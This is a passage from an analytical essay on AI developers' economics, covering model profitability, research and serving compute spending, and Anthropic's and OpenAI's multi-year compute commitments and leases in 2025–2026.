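| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn | +$1bn |

The company loses $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, although each model brings in twice what it cost to train. It loses money because training the next model costs more than the current one brings in. The fast-growing software firm in the first section lost money in the same way, because each new cohort of customers cost more than existing customers were paying.

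If the developer could record each model's training cost in the year the model earns revenue, it would report the profits in the last column. Film studios do something similar when they spread a film's cost over the revenue they expect it to earn. But changing the accounting would not change the developer's cash position. By the end of 2025, the developer would still have paid out $8.9 billion more than it had received.

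Amodei describes two ways the growth in training spending could end. In one, developers eventually cannot make models any larger, so training bills stop rising and the business becomes very profitable. If his example continued, the $10 billion model would bring in $20 billion in 2026, and a developer that spent $10 billion on training that year and every year after would make $10 billion a year. In the other, models stop improving, and the developer takes a one-time loss on its last training bill and goes back to its earlier size.

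That one-time loss could far exceed the earlier profits. If the $10 billion model brought in only $2 billion, as its predecessor did, the developer would lose $8 billion on it, after a combined profit of $1.1 billion on the previous two models. When each training bill is ten times the last, the newest is always larger than all the earlier ones together. A record of profitable models is therefore weak evidence that the company as a whole will be profitable. According to the essay, customers also have to keep spending ten times as much with each generation, and cheaper models from rivals could shorten the time in which an expensive one earns money.

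Amodei acknowledges that his example leaves out the cost of serving the model, but he treats it as a detail. That cost can determine whether the model makes a profit. At a gross margin of 50 per cent, $200 million of revenue leaves $100 million, just enough to cover the training cost. At 33 per cent, OpenAI's adjusted margin for 2025, it leaves $66 million and the model loses money. At 85 per cent it leaves $170 million. To break even at a gross margin of *m*, a model has to bring in 1/*m* times its training cost, which is about three times at 33 per cent, twice at 50 per cent and 1.2 times at 85 per cent.

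### What GPT-5 earned in four months

Epoch AI tested the argument on GPT-5, using press reports of OpenAI's finances. The reports give figures only for the whole company, so Epoch AI counted everything OpenAI sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, including ChatGPT subscriptions and sales of older models.

| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn |
| Inference, for paying and free users | $4bn |
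| Pay of staff who ran the products | $1bn |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5bn |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2bn |
| Research and development in the four months before launch | $5bn |

Gross profit was about $2 billion, and the other running costs were about as large. Epoch AI's central estimate of the operating margin before research is −5 per cent, with a 90 per cent range from −30 to 10 per cent. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue, or some $1.2 billion. Epoch AI leaves that payment out of the margins because it mostly divides the proceeds between the two companies rather than reflecting the cost of running a model. With the payment included, OpenAI made a loss even before research.

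Epoch AI estimated the cost of developing GPT-5 by assuming that work began after OpenAI released its earlier model o3 in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development that year, or about $5 billion over the four months before GPT-5's launch. The $2 billion of gross profit covered two-fifths of this. At the same rate of sales, GPT-5 would have needed ten months as the main model to cover it all. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 after four months.

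Even under more generous assumptions about serving, GPT-5's gross profit would not cover its development costs. At a gross margin of 45 per cent, the top of Epoch AI's range, gross profit would be about $2.7 billion. Epoch AI also estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of inference spending went on free users. If OpenAI counted all of that as marketing, gross profit would rise only to between $3.6 billion and $4 billion.

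The $5 billion is much less certain. It includes all of OpenAI's research in those months, some of which had little to do with GPT-5, but leaves out the earlier work on o1 and o3 that GPT-5 built on. Epoch AI calls the calculation illustrative because there is no clear way to assign research to one model. Amodei's claim would hold for GPT-5 if the cost included only the final training run and that run cost less than $2 billion, but OpenAI also had to pay for the experiments.

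Stopping the count in December also leaves out later revenue. Some people who subscribed to ChatGPT because of GPT-5 stayed after GPT-5.2 came out, and such customers can keep paying for years. But OpenAI kept them partly by training GPT-5.2, a replacement it needed within months.

Anthropic no longer reports margins similar to GPT-5's, which were Epoch AI's reason for thinking in January 2026 that GPT-5 might be typical. Anthropic's gross profit in the first half of 2026 was $13.9 billion, more than its total expenses for all of 2025. Epoch AI, in a separate breakdown of developers' spending, puts those expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute. Some of the models Anthropic was selling by June came from research done in 2026, but the gap is wide enough to allow for that.

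### How quickly new models take over the sales

Models released in the six months to 30 September 2026 earned more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, takes this figure from the company's filing and compares the business to Hollywood, where a studio's success depends on its next film. He concludes that a frontier model is an asset with a half-life of six months.

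The figure does not quite show that, because Anthropic was growing so fast. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of the year, $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. That leaves $4.73 billion for the first quarter, all of it earned by models released by the end of March. Even if those models' sales had not fallen at all, they would have made up only 28 per cent of third-quarter revenue.

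Their actual share was under 20 per cent, or less than $3.4 billion. So their sales fell by more than 25 per cent in six months, and probably by more from their peak. A half-life of six months would put their share at 14 per cent, which is consistent with the disclosure but not confirmed by it. Even a 25 per cent fall is fast by software standards. The example firm in the first section, which loses 2 per cent of its customers a month, would lose about 11 per cent in six months.

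Most of the sales that old models lost probably went to Anthropic's newer ones, since its established business customers were spending far more in September than a year before. Condition 2 depends mainly on how much Anthropic would have lost if it had released no new models.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, and says summer may also have reduced use. Armstrong adds that Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its rules, mostly developers training their own models on Claude's answers, and that these customers had accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of revenue. Revenue still rose, so a few months of falling behind seem to have slowed Anthropic's growth without shrinking its existing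 sales. But Anthropic kept releasing models throughout the quarter, so this is little evidence of what would happen to revenue in a year without a new one.

### What a successor inherits

Some research outlasts the model it was meant for. A developer can reuse training data, software and the results of experiments, including those that failed. Epoch AI notes that the research for GPT-5 probably informs later models such as GPT-6. A developer may also release several versions of the same underlying model. GPT-5.2, though, apparently had a new design, so OpenAI may have had to repeat the most expensive part of the training after only four months.

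Inherited knowledge makes a model look cheaper, but by less than one might expect, because part of the cost of its predecessors' research also counts toward it. Suppose half of each research budget is useful for one generation only, and the other half is equally useful for three. Of a $5 billion budget, the current model then bears $2.5 billion for the short-lived half and $0.83 billion for its share of the long-lived half. If the two previous budgets were also $5 billion, it bears another $0.83 billion from each, for a total of $5 billion, the same as if the cost had not been spread.

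This calculation gives a lower cost only when budgets are growing. If each budget is three times the last, the charges carried over from earlier budgets are $0.28 billion and $0.09 billion, and the total is $3.7 billion. That is about a quarter less than $5 billion, but still nearly twice the gross profit that Epoch AI estimated for GPT-5.

These sums leave out the value of long-lived knowledge. A developer that already knows how to train a good model could cut its research sharply and still make modest improvements. It loses that advantage as the knowledge spreads. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and rivals can train on a model's answers, as some of Anthropic's customers were doing.

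AI is also starting to change how long research stays useful. Rijo quotes a warning in Anthropic's amended filing that the company "may imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Armstrong expects models to lose their value sooner as they get better at producing their successors. That seems likely if every developer speeds up together. But AI could also make each new model cheaper to develop, and a shorter life would then matter less.

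### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI's breakdown covers Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they published when they listed their shares in January 2026. The Anthropic figures rest on press reports of its projections from December 2025, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

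| $ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Serving compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff and other costs | 2,900 | 134 | 120 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Research compute per dollar of serving | $1.52 | $3.74 | $20.33 |
| Research compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

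All three spent more on research compute than on serving, and the imbalance was greater at companies with less revenue. A competitive model is expensive to develop even if hardly anyone uses it. Training resembles writing software in that the cost does not rise with each new customer, so a large company can spread it over more sales. Anthropic spent 91 cents on research compute for each dollar of revenue in 2025, while Z.ai spent nearly seven dollars.

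Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing in the first half of 2026 is too high to be compute alone. If the whole $2.4 billion cost of revenue was compute, about $6.5 billion of the total compute bill remained for research and everything else. Kahn's figure is $3.2 billion higher, which is about what one would expect Anthropic to pay its researchers and engineers, including shares. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports staff costs for the whole company of $1.86 billion in the second quarter alone.

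The rest of the income statement fits this reading. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $0.69 billion, so its operating costs came to $16.98 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for cost of revenue and $9.7 billion for research leaves $4.9 billion for marketing, administration and the cloud companies' share of sales, which is plausible. The $9.7 billion is therefore very probably all of Anthropic's research and development expense, pay included. (It matches Epoch AI's figure for the company's total expenses in 2025 only by coincidence.)

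On that reading, Anthropic spent 60 per cent of its revenue on research and development, compared with 15 per cent at Salesforce and 23 per cent at the median listed software firm. The best estimate for research compute alone is $6.5 billion or a little less, because that figure may include idle chips and the cost of serving free users.

### A break-even rule for research

A developer can pay for research out of its own sales only up to its gross profit. If it spends *I* on serving customers this year and its gross margin is *m*, its revenue is *I*/(1 − *m*) and its gross profit is *I* × *m*/(1 − *m*).

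Research this year produces the models that customers will use next year, so it makes sense to measure it against next year's business. If serving costs grow *g*-fold, next year's will be *g* × *I*. If the developer spends *k* dollars on research compute now for each dollar it will spend on serving next year, its research compute costs *k* × *g* × *I*. Before staff and other costs, it has left

surplus = *I* × [*m*/(1 − *m*) − *k* × *g*]

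Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on serving this year and expects that to triple next year. It sets this year's spending on research compute equal to next year's serving bill, or $3 billion, so *k* is 1 and *g* is 3. At a gross margin of 50 per cent, it has $2 billion of revenue and $1 billion of gross profit, and ends up $2 billion short after paying for research. At a margin of 85 per cent, it has $6.67 billion of revenue and $5.67 billion of gross profit, and ends up with a surplus of about $2.7 billion. It breaks even at a margin of 75 per cent.

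Faster growth raises the margin that a developer needs to break even. With *k* still at 1, that margin is 50 per cent if serving costs stay flat, 67 per cent if they double and 83 per cent if they grow fivefold. A developer with a 50 per cent margin could therefore make large losses while it grew and break even on compute as soon as it stopped growing, which is Amodei's argument in another form.

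Checking the rule against a developer's current figures requires no forecast, because *k* × *g* is this year's spending on research compute divided by this year's serving cost. By Epoch AI's figures, that ratio was 1.52 at Anthropic in 2025. With a gross margin of 40 per cent, the company's revenue fell $2.3 billion short of covering serving and research compute, before salaries.

For the first half of 2026 the ratio is about 2.7, or $6.5 billion divided by $2.4 billion. Research had grown even faster than serving. But gross profit had risen from 67 cents for each dollar of serving to $5.79, and the surplus was

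2.4 × (5.79 − 2.73) = about $7.3 billion

The real ratio is 2.7, close to the 3 in the example. Anthropic's cost of revenue grew 2.35-fold over the year to mid-2026. If it grows as much again, *k* is about 1.2, which means Anthropic is spending slightly more on research compute now than it will spend on serving a year later.

The surplus is the same however Anthropic divides its chips between customers and research, which was the main doubt about its gross margin. If serving cost $4 billion and research $4.9 billion, the margin would fall to 75 per cent and the ratio to about 1.2, but revenue minus all compute would still be $7.3 billion. Staff, the cloud companies' share, marketing and other costs came to $8 billion, so the half-year ended in an operating loss. To break even after those costs, Anthropic would have needed a ratio of about 2.4.

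Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar of compute in early 2025 (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*) and about 67 cents in the last quarter of that year (Tully). The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | All compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Left after compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
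| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | $1.3bn | −$1.67bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | $6.0bn | +$0.97bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | $7.1bn | −$0.57bn |

Expensive short-term deals supplied about half of Anthropic's compute in the third quarter. The company's operating loss also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company's adjusted operating margin, which excludes those charges and pay in shares, fell from 19 to 15 per cent.

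Anthropic can therefore treat training as a yearly running cost and come close to covering it, without assuming that this year's models will earn revenue for long. This depends on its gross margin staying high. At a ratio of 2.7, the surplus over compute disappears if the margin falls to 73 per cent.

OpenAI depends much more on research paying off later. It had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI estimates that about 40 per cent of OpenAI's compute that year went on inference. The other 60 per cent was 1.5 times as much, and at that ratio OpenAI needs a gross margin of 60 per cent to break even on compute. Its gross margin in the first quarter of 2026 was 39 per cent. If the ratio has not changed, the company falls 86 cents short on compute for every dollar it spends on serving. Its own margin forecasts for the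 coming years range from 52 to 67 per cent, so some are below break-even and some are above it.

Slower growth would close that gap only if OpenAI could also cut its research spending. The rule assumes that a developer bases its research budget on its own future sales, but a developer whose sales have stalled may have to match its rivals' spending to keep its customers. In the formula, *k* would then rise as *g* fell, and research spending would stay the same. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has stopped trying to build a better model than the other, so it is still unknown whether either could cut research without losing customers.

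## Renting, leasing and owning compute

A developer that cuts back its research saves little if it has already promised to pay for the chips. Under condition 3, a company must be able to cut its spending when growth stalls. A software start-up that rents servers by the hour can do this almost at once. If it spends $1 million a month on servers and loses 30 per cent of its customers, it can switch off nearly 30 per cent of the servers and save close to $300,000 a month.

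Anthropic usually orders capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and many of the contracts run for five years or more. Ordering ahead is especially risky for a company that grows fast. Suppose a developer with revenue of $10 billion a year expects to grow tenfold each year and orders the capacity it will need in 18 months. That capacity would support revenue of $316 billion a year. If the developer grows fivefold a year instead, its revenue will reach $112 billion, which is 65 per cent below plan. A software firm that expects to grow by 30 per cent a year but grows by 15 per cent would be only 17 per cent below plan after 18 months.

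### Who pays for the chips

Someone has to buy chips and put up a building to house them before a developer can use them. The developer can rent computing capacity from a cloud company that does this, lease equipment that another firm has bought, or build its own data centre.

When a developer buys cloud computing, a company such as Amazon or Google owns everything and records the depreciation. The developer records an expense as the capacity becomes available. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic got most of its compute this way until recently, but is increasingly leasing equipment directly.

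Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's leases. Investors have agreed to lend $34.5 billion to AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this deal. It uses the money to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. Other companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres for Anthropic's use, so Anthropic did not need to have either sum itself.

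American accounting rules treat a lease that covers most of the equipment's working life much like a purchase with borrowed money. Suppose a cloud company and a leasing company would each charge $2.37 billion a year for $10 billion of chips that last five years, enough to repay the purchase price with 6 per cent interest.

| First year, $10bn of chips | Cloud purchase | Equipment lease | Own data centre |
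|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys the chips | Cloud company | Leasing company | Developer |
| Cash the developer pays | $2.4bn | $2.4bn | $10bn |
| Charge against operating profit | $2.4bn | $2.0bn | $2.0bn |
| Interest, charged below operating profit | None | $0.6bn | None, if it pays from its own cash |

The lease improves reported operating profit by about $0.4 billion, although the developer pays the same cash and its total cost for the year is slightly higher. As Anthropic moves from cloud purchases to leases, this accounting difference alone will probably raise its operating profit a little.

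Anthropic's own capital spending is still small. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. That was 3 per cent of revenue, compared with 1.4 per cent at Salesforce. But by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Some of its power agreements run for 20 years, compared with five for the chip leases.

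Anthropic can avoid the capital spending because it has given up much of its freedom to cancel. Lenders put up $34.5 billion for the TPUs because Anthropic had promised five years of payments. A start-up that rents by the hour also avoids the capital spending, but it doesn't need to make a long commitment because its supplier can rent the same server to any of thousands of other customers the next day. If Anthropic cancelled, few companies could take over a gigawatt of computing capacity.

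### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run.

The estimate is for a hypothetical American site, owned by a large cloud company and filled with one type of Nvidia server. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment draws 71 per cent of its maximum power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14 per cent to that, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, roughly two-thirds of the running costs.

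Anthropic's deals suggest the estimate is about right. Per gigawatt, the TPUs cost at most $34.5 billion and the loans for the five data centres come to $10.6 billion, for a total of up to about $45 billion.

To compare the $38 billion with a yearly bill, Epoch AI converts it into an annual cost. For equipment that lasts *n* years, at a discount rate of *r*, the owner has to recover this fraction of the price each year:

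*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At a discount rate of 8 per cent, $1 billion of servers costs $250 million a year if they last five years, $388 million if they last three and $192 million if they last seven. Epoch AI calculates a total cost of about $8.5 billion a year for the whole data centre. That total would be about $13 billion if the chips and other computing equipment lasted only three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

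### How long chips stay useful

The argument over chip lifetimes is about the difference between $7 billion and $13 billion a year. An owner that spreads the cost of its chips over too many years overstates its profits, and later has to write off chips that are worth less than its accounts show. Dubach argues in *AI Capex Arms Race* that this may be happening. On his reading of Epoch AI's figures, the cost of inference is falling 50- to 200-fold a year, so today's chips could lose their value sooner than their owners assume.

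Falling inference costs don't necessarily mean that old chips are losing value, because much of the fall comes from better software and smaller models that also run on old chips. If a chip produces ten times as many tokens and each sells for a tenth of the price, the chip earns as much as before. An old chip loses value when newer chips produce the same tokens much more cheaply.

Once an owner has paid for a data centre, it is worth operating as long as it brings in more than its running costs, which are only about a tenth of the total annual cost in Epoch AI's model. So a chip can stay in use for many years after it stops earning enough to justify its purchase price.

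A shortage of power changes this calculation. Suppose a gigawatt of old chips brings in $3 billion a year after running costs, while a gigawatt of new ones would bring in $12 billion and cost $6 billion a year to buy. An owner with enough power for both would add the new chips and keep the old, but one with no spare power would earn more by replacing the old chips, even though they still make money.

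For now, demand is strong enough to keep existing chips in use. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic paid well above its usual prices for capacity at short notice. Those prices are weak evidence of what a 2026 chip will be worth in 2030, when owners will have installed far more capacity. Under a five-year lease, Anthropic carries most of the risk that the chips lose value, because its payments stay the same even if they become obsolete in year three.

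### The cloud companies' cash

Cloud companies do much of the capital spending that developers avoid. By July 2026, Wall Street analysts expected the largest technology companies to spend about $730 billion on AI infrastructure that year, up from a forecast of $485 billion in January, according to The Next Web (2026).

Epoch AI compares capital spending at Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Oracle and Meta with their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Capital spending was growing by about 70 per cent a year and operating cash flow by 23 per cent. In June, Epoch AI expected spending to overtake cash flow in the third quarter, but Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that the big cloud companies' combined spending had already passed their cash flow in the second.

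The surplus can shrink quickly, as Amazon's did. In the year to March 2026, its operations generated $148.5 billion in cash, 30 per cent more than the year before, but only $1.2 billion was left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion.

These companies are still very profitable and can borrow. But they are paying for data centres partly because developers have promised to rent them, so they have good reason to hold developers to their contracts. If they built more slowly, developers would also find it harder to get extra capacity at short notice.

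### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to $900.9 billion in the 10 November 2026 version of its filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Most of this is for compute and supporting infrastructure. The total was $895.4 billion eight days earlier.

| When the commitments fall due | Amount | Average per year |
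|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3bn | $30bn |

About half of the total is owed to four suppliers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists at least $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. The five-year equipment leases with Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, add $161 billion.

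Earlier totals were lower, mainly because they covered fewer contracts. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, a September Reuters story carried by KSL, was based on a confidential draft of the filing and covered six partners. Its total consists of $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, $31.4 billion for Microsoft, $161.2 billion for the Broadcom leases, up to $84.5 billion for Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and about $20 billion for the chip maker AMD.

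The first public filing, on 26 October, left the overall total blank, as Rijo points out, and published totals then varied widely. Forlini (2026) reported planned compute spending of up to $567 billion, while Downing (2026) reported $800 billion for chip contracts. New deals explain only a little of the rise since September. The commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft grew by about $24 billion between the draft and the November filing, while the reported total grew by $377 billion.

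Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the next year, slightly more than the $67.8 billion it would bring in over four quarters like the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) projects that revenue for the four quarters after September will be $193.6 billion if sales keep growing by 47 per cent a quarter, or $81.7 billion if the growth rate keeps falling by about two-thirds each quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters.

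On the slower path, Anthropic would have $11 billion left after meeting the commitments. Its other operating costs were about $5.7 billion in the third quarter, excluding the charge for matching employees' donations. At that rate, they would total about $23 billion over a year, leaving Anthropic about $12 billion short. It could cover the shortfall from its cash, and it pays part of its staff costs in shares. But the bills rise again from late 2027, and, as Kahn points out, customers can leave at any time.

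### How much Anthropic could cancel

In the September draft, about 80 per cent of the $518 billion was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. That matches the share owed to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom. The Google agreement is a take-or-pay commitment. Anthropic writes, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." The Amazon agreement has similar terms. Anthropic can leave the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and neither side can end the Broadcom leases unless the other defaults.

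Cape Fear Advisors classify $213.8 billion, or 24 per cent, of the $895.4 billion total as terminable or conditional. That is an upper limit on what Anthropic could choose to cancel, because many of the conditions depend on its suppliers. For example, $34.9 billion of its commitment to the cloud provider Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Other contracts depend on a supplier's ability to raise money or get regulatory approval.

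These conditions might still help Anthropic in a slump. If demand for AI fell everywhere, lenders would probably stop financing data centres, some suppliers would fail to deliver, and Anthropic would owe less. But the same conditions could just as easily leave Anthropic short of capacity if lenders became nervous in a year when its own sales were strong.

Very little of the conditional amount falls due soon. Of the $69.8 billion that Anthropic then expected to pay in the year to September 2027, $4.3 billion was terminable or conditional, and the other 94 per cent was firm.

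SpaceX is Anthropic's most flexible supplier. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. A second agreement raises the total cost to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Both contracts have initial periods, so the earliest they could end is April and May 2027.

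Anthropic's published total probably counts SpaceX only up to those dates. Cape Fear Advisors attributes about $46 billion of the year's payments to longer-term firm contracts. Subtracting that and the $4.3 billion from the year's payments leaves about $20 billion, roughly what SpaceX would charge until the spring. If the total does stop at those dates, Anthropic plans to spend more on compute than its commitments show, and the extra is the part it could cut.

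Salesforce or the example firm in the first section could cut most of its growth spending within a few months. Anthropic could end its deal with SpaceX by next summer and save up to $37 billion a year, but it would still owe nearly all of the $70.7 billion.

### Are the sums modest?

The analysts at SemiAnalysis think investors worry too much about these commitments. In Xu's (许) account of their discussion, Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros argues that Anthropic got good terms. He puts its recent deal with the data-centre company Nscale at about $100 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $500 billion would buy five gigawatts, and Anthropic has contracted for considerably more. He adds that some of its agreements commit it for only 90 days, and that $500 billion is manageable for a company with annualised revenue of $80 billion.

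He was speaking on 27 October, before Anthropic published the larger total. The argument about price largely survives the update. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter post on Anthropic's data centres, gives its planned capacity as 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. Spread over 15 gigawatts, $900.9 billion is $60 billion each, still well below the Nscale price. (Even $60 billion is more than Epoch AI's construction cost, because it covers years of rent, electricity and the supplier's profit.)

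The claim about flexibility is weaker. Ontiveros counts the large cloud companies as flexible suppliers, but Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimum payments. The contracts may still allow some freedom over timing. If the Google minimum covers the whole period to July 2033 rather than each year, Anthropic could buy less in a bad year and make it up later. A low price per gigawatt also doesn't help a developer that has no customers for that capacity.

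Ontiveros compares Anthropic with OpenAI, which once had commitments of $1.4 trillion and annualised revenue of $20 billion, a ratio of 70 to 1. By his figures, Anthropic's ratio was about 6 to 1. It is 11 to 1 with the newer total. OpenAI's revenue has since grown to about $10 billion a quarter, which would lower its ratio to 35 to 1 if the commitments have not changed.

The $1.4 trillion figure is old, and OpenAI's more recent numbers are mostly in gigawatts. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes an April 2026 memo in which OpenAI said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and was planning for 30 by 2030. It had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. At Epoch AI's construction cost per gigawatt, 30 gigawatts would require about $1.1 trillion of capital, whoever provides it.

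Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, well above the $30 billion of revenue it had forecast for the year. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI is therefore less able than Anthropic to absorb a year of disappointing revenue, unless more of its contracts turn out to be cancellable.

### Two quarters in 2026

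Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as compute costs began to grow faster than revenue. Revenue growth slowed from 144 to 47 per cent, while growth in compute costs rose from 64 to 77 per cent.

Between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, Anthropic probably ordered the long-term capacity that arrived in the second quarter. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, so it could hardly have ordered enough for a quarter in which it would sell ten times that amount. When demand exceeded this capacity, its chips were busy and its margin rose. It then had to buy more capacity at short notice.

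Anthropic says the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in its third-quarter bill "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, but does not say how much more. If the premium was 50 per cent, the same capacity would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. The saving of $1.7 billion would have turned the quarter's loss into a profit of $1.1 billion.

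A premium of that size would also explain the entire rise in compute costs, from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The true premium could be higher, because Anthropic used its chips more efficiently over the same period, or lower, if Anthropic bought some of the extra capacity for research that has not yet earned anything.

Nolan reports that total operating costs rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Compute and the $2.0 billion non-cash charge for donations account for most of the increase. Sales were still growing in the third quarter, but costs grew faster.

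### If sales fall short

A real shortfall would do more damage. Suppose a developer plans for revenue of $100 billion next year. It has committed to $60 billion of compute and expects $15 billion of other costs, which leaves a profit of $25 billion. If revenue comes in 30 per cent below plan, at $70 billion, and the developer can't reduce either cost, it loses $5 billion. It breaks even when revenue is 25 per cent below plan.

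The developer could protect itself by renting a third of its capacity on short notice. If this costs 50 per cent more, it pays $30 billion for capacity that would otherwise cost $20 billion, and its planned profit falls by $10 billion to $15 billion. But if sales are 30 per cent short, it can give 90 days' notice at the start of the year and pay only $7.5 billion, for the first quarter. It then makes a profit of $7.5 billion instead of a loss of $5 billion, an improvement of $12.5 billion.

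A developer with spare capacity might also rent it out. SpaceX does this, renting Anthropic part of the data centres it also uses for its own AI models. This works well while chips are scarce, but if demand for AI fell across the industry, many owners would be looking for tenants at once.

The developer could also buy more compute than its plan requires. The table shows its profit if it commits to $60 billion of compute, enough for $100 billion of sales, or to $78 billion, enough for $130 billion.

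| What customers want to buy | Profit with $60bn committed | Profit with $78bn committed |
|---|---|---|
| $70bn | −$5bn | −$23bn |
| $100bn | $25bn | $7bn |
| $130bn | $25bn, or $28bn with short-term capacity | $37bn |

The extra $18 billion is wasted unless demand is high. If demand is high, the larger commitment earns $9 billion more than the smaller one topped up with short-term capacity at a 50 per cent premium. The developer should therefore make the larger commitment only if it thinks the chance of high demand is more than two in three. The chance has to be that high because a developer that orders too much pays the full price of capacity it can't use, whereas one that orders too little pays only a premium on the capacity it is missing.

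### The cost of buying too little

The table assumes that short-term capacity is available, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic could not get enough. Axios' *AI's compute wars* describes paying customers who ran into usage limits and outages. Anthropic restricted use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by promising to double its own usage limits. A shortage therefore also costs a developer the revenue from any customers who switch and do not come back.

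OpenAI used the shortage in its April memo to investors, arguing that compute had become "a product constraint". It estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. Kim agreed and wrote that Anthropic would probably suffer for having underestimated demand.

Anthropic's shortage of chips did cost it money, because it bought expensive capacity in the third quarter. But it does not seem to have lost the market. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter despite the shortage, and its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was well above OpenAI's $10 billion. How much more it would have sold with enough chips is unknown.

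Amodei defended the cautious approach at a conference in December 2025, saying Anthropic plans around a low-growth case, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so it can still pay its bills if sales disappoint. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some competitors, and that some of them did not seem to have worked through the risks they were taking. Axios quotes him as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

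His argument is strongest for a company that can't cancel its orders and doesn't know whether it will grow fivefold or tenfold. It is harder to reconcile with what Anthropic has done since. The company now expects to have 9.5 gigawatts in 2027, more than OpenAI predicted in April, and has committed to pay $900.9 billion. Anthropic could still be planning for the 10th percentile if its forecasts have risen as fast as its sales, but that low case would have to be far higher than it was a year ago.

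Anthropic has limited the risk through an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. It secures space and power in dedicated data centres early, but waits to commit to chips until it has a clearer idea of what it needs. Servers make up about 60 per cent of the total cost of a data centre in Epoch AI's model, so this postpones most of the cost. Anthropic also intends to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as the new sites open. That should raise its profit margin, but would leave it with less spending it could cancel on 90 days' notice.

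## Prices, rivals and whether customers stay

Anthropic has committed to paying for compute for years ahead, but few of its customers have made similar commitments to Anthropic. Condition 4 requires that customers stay and that competition from rivals does not eliminate the margin.

### What holds a software customer

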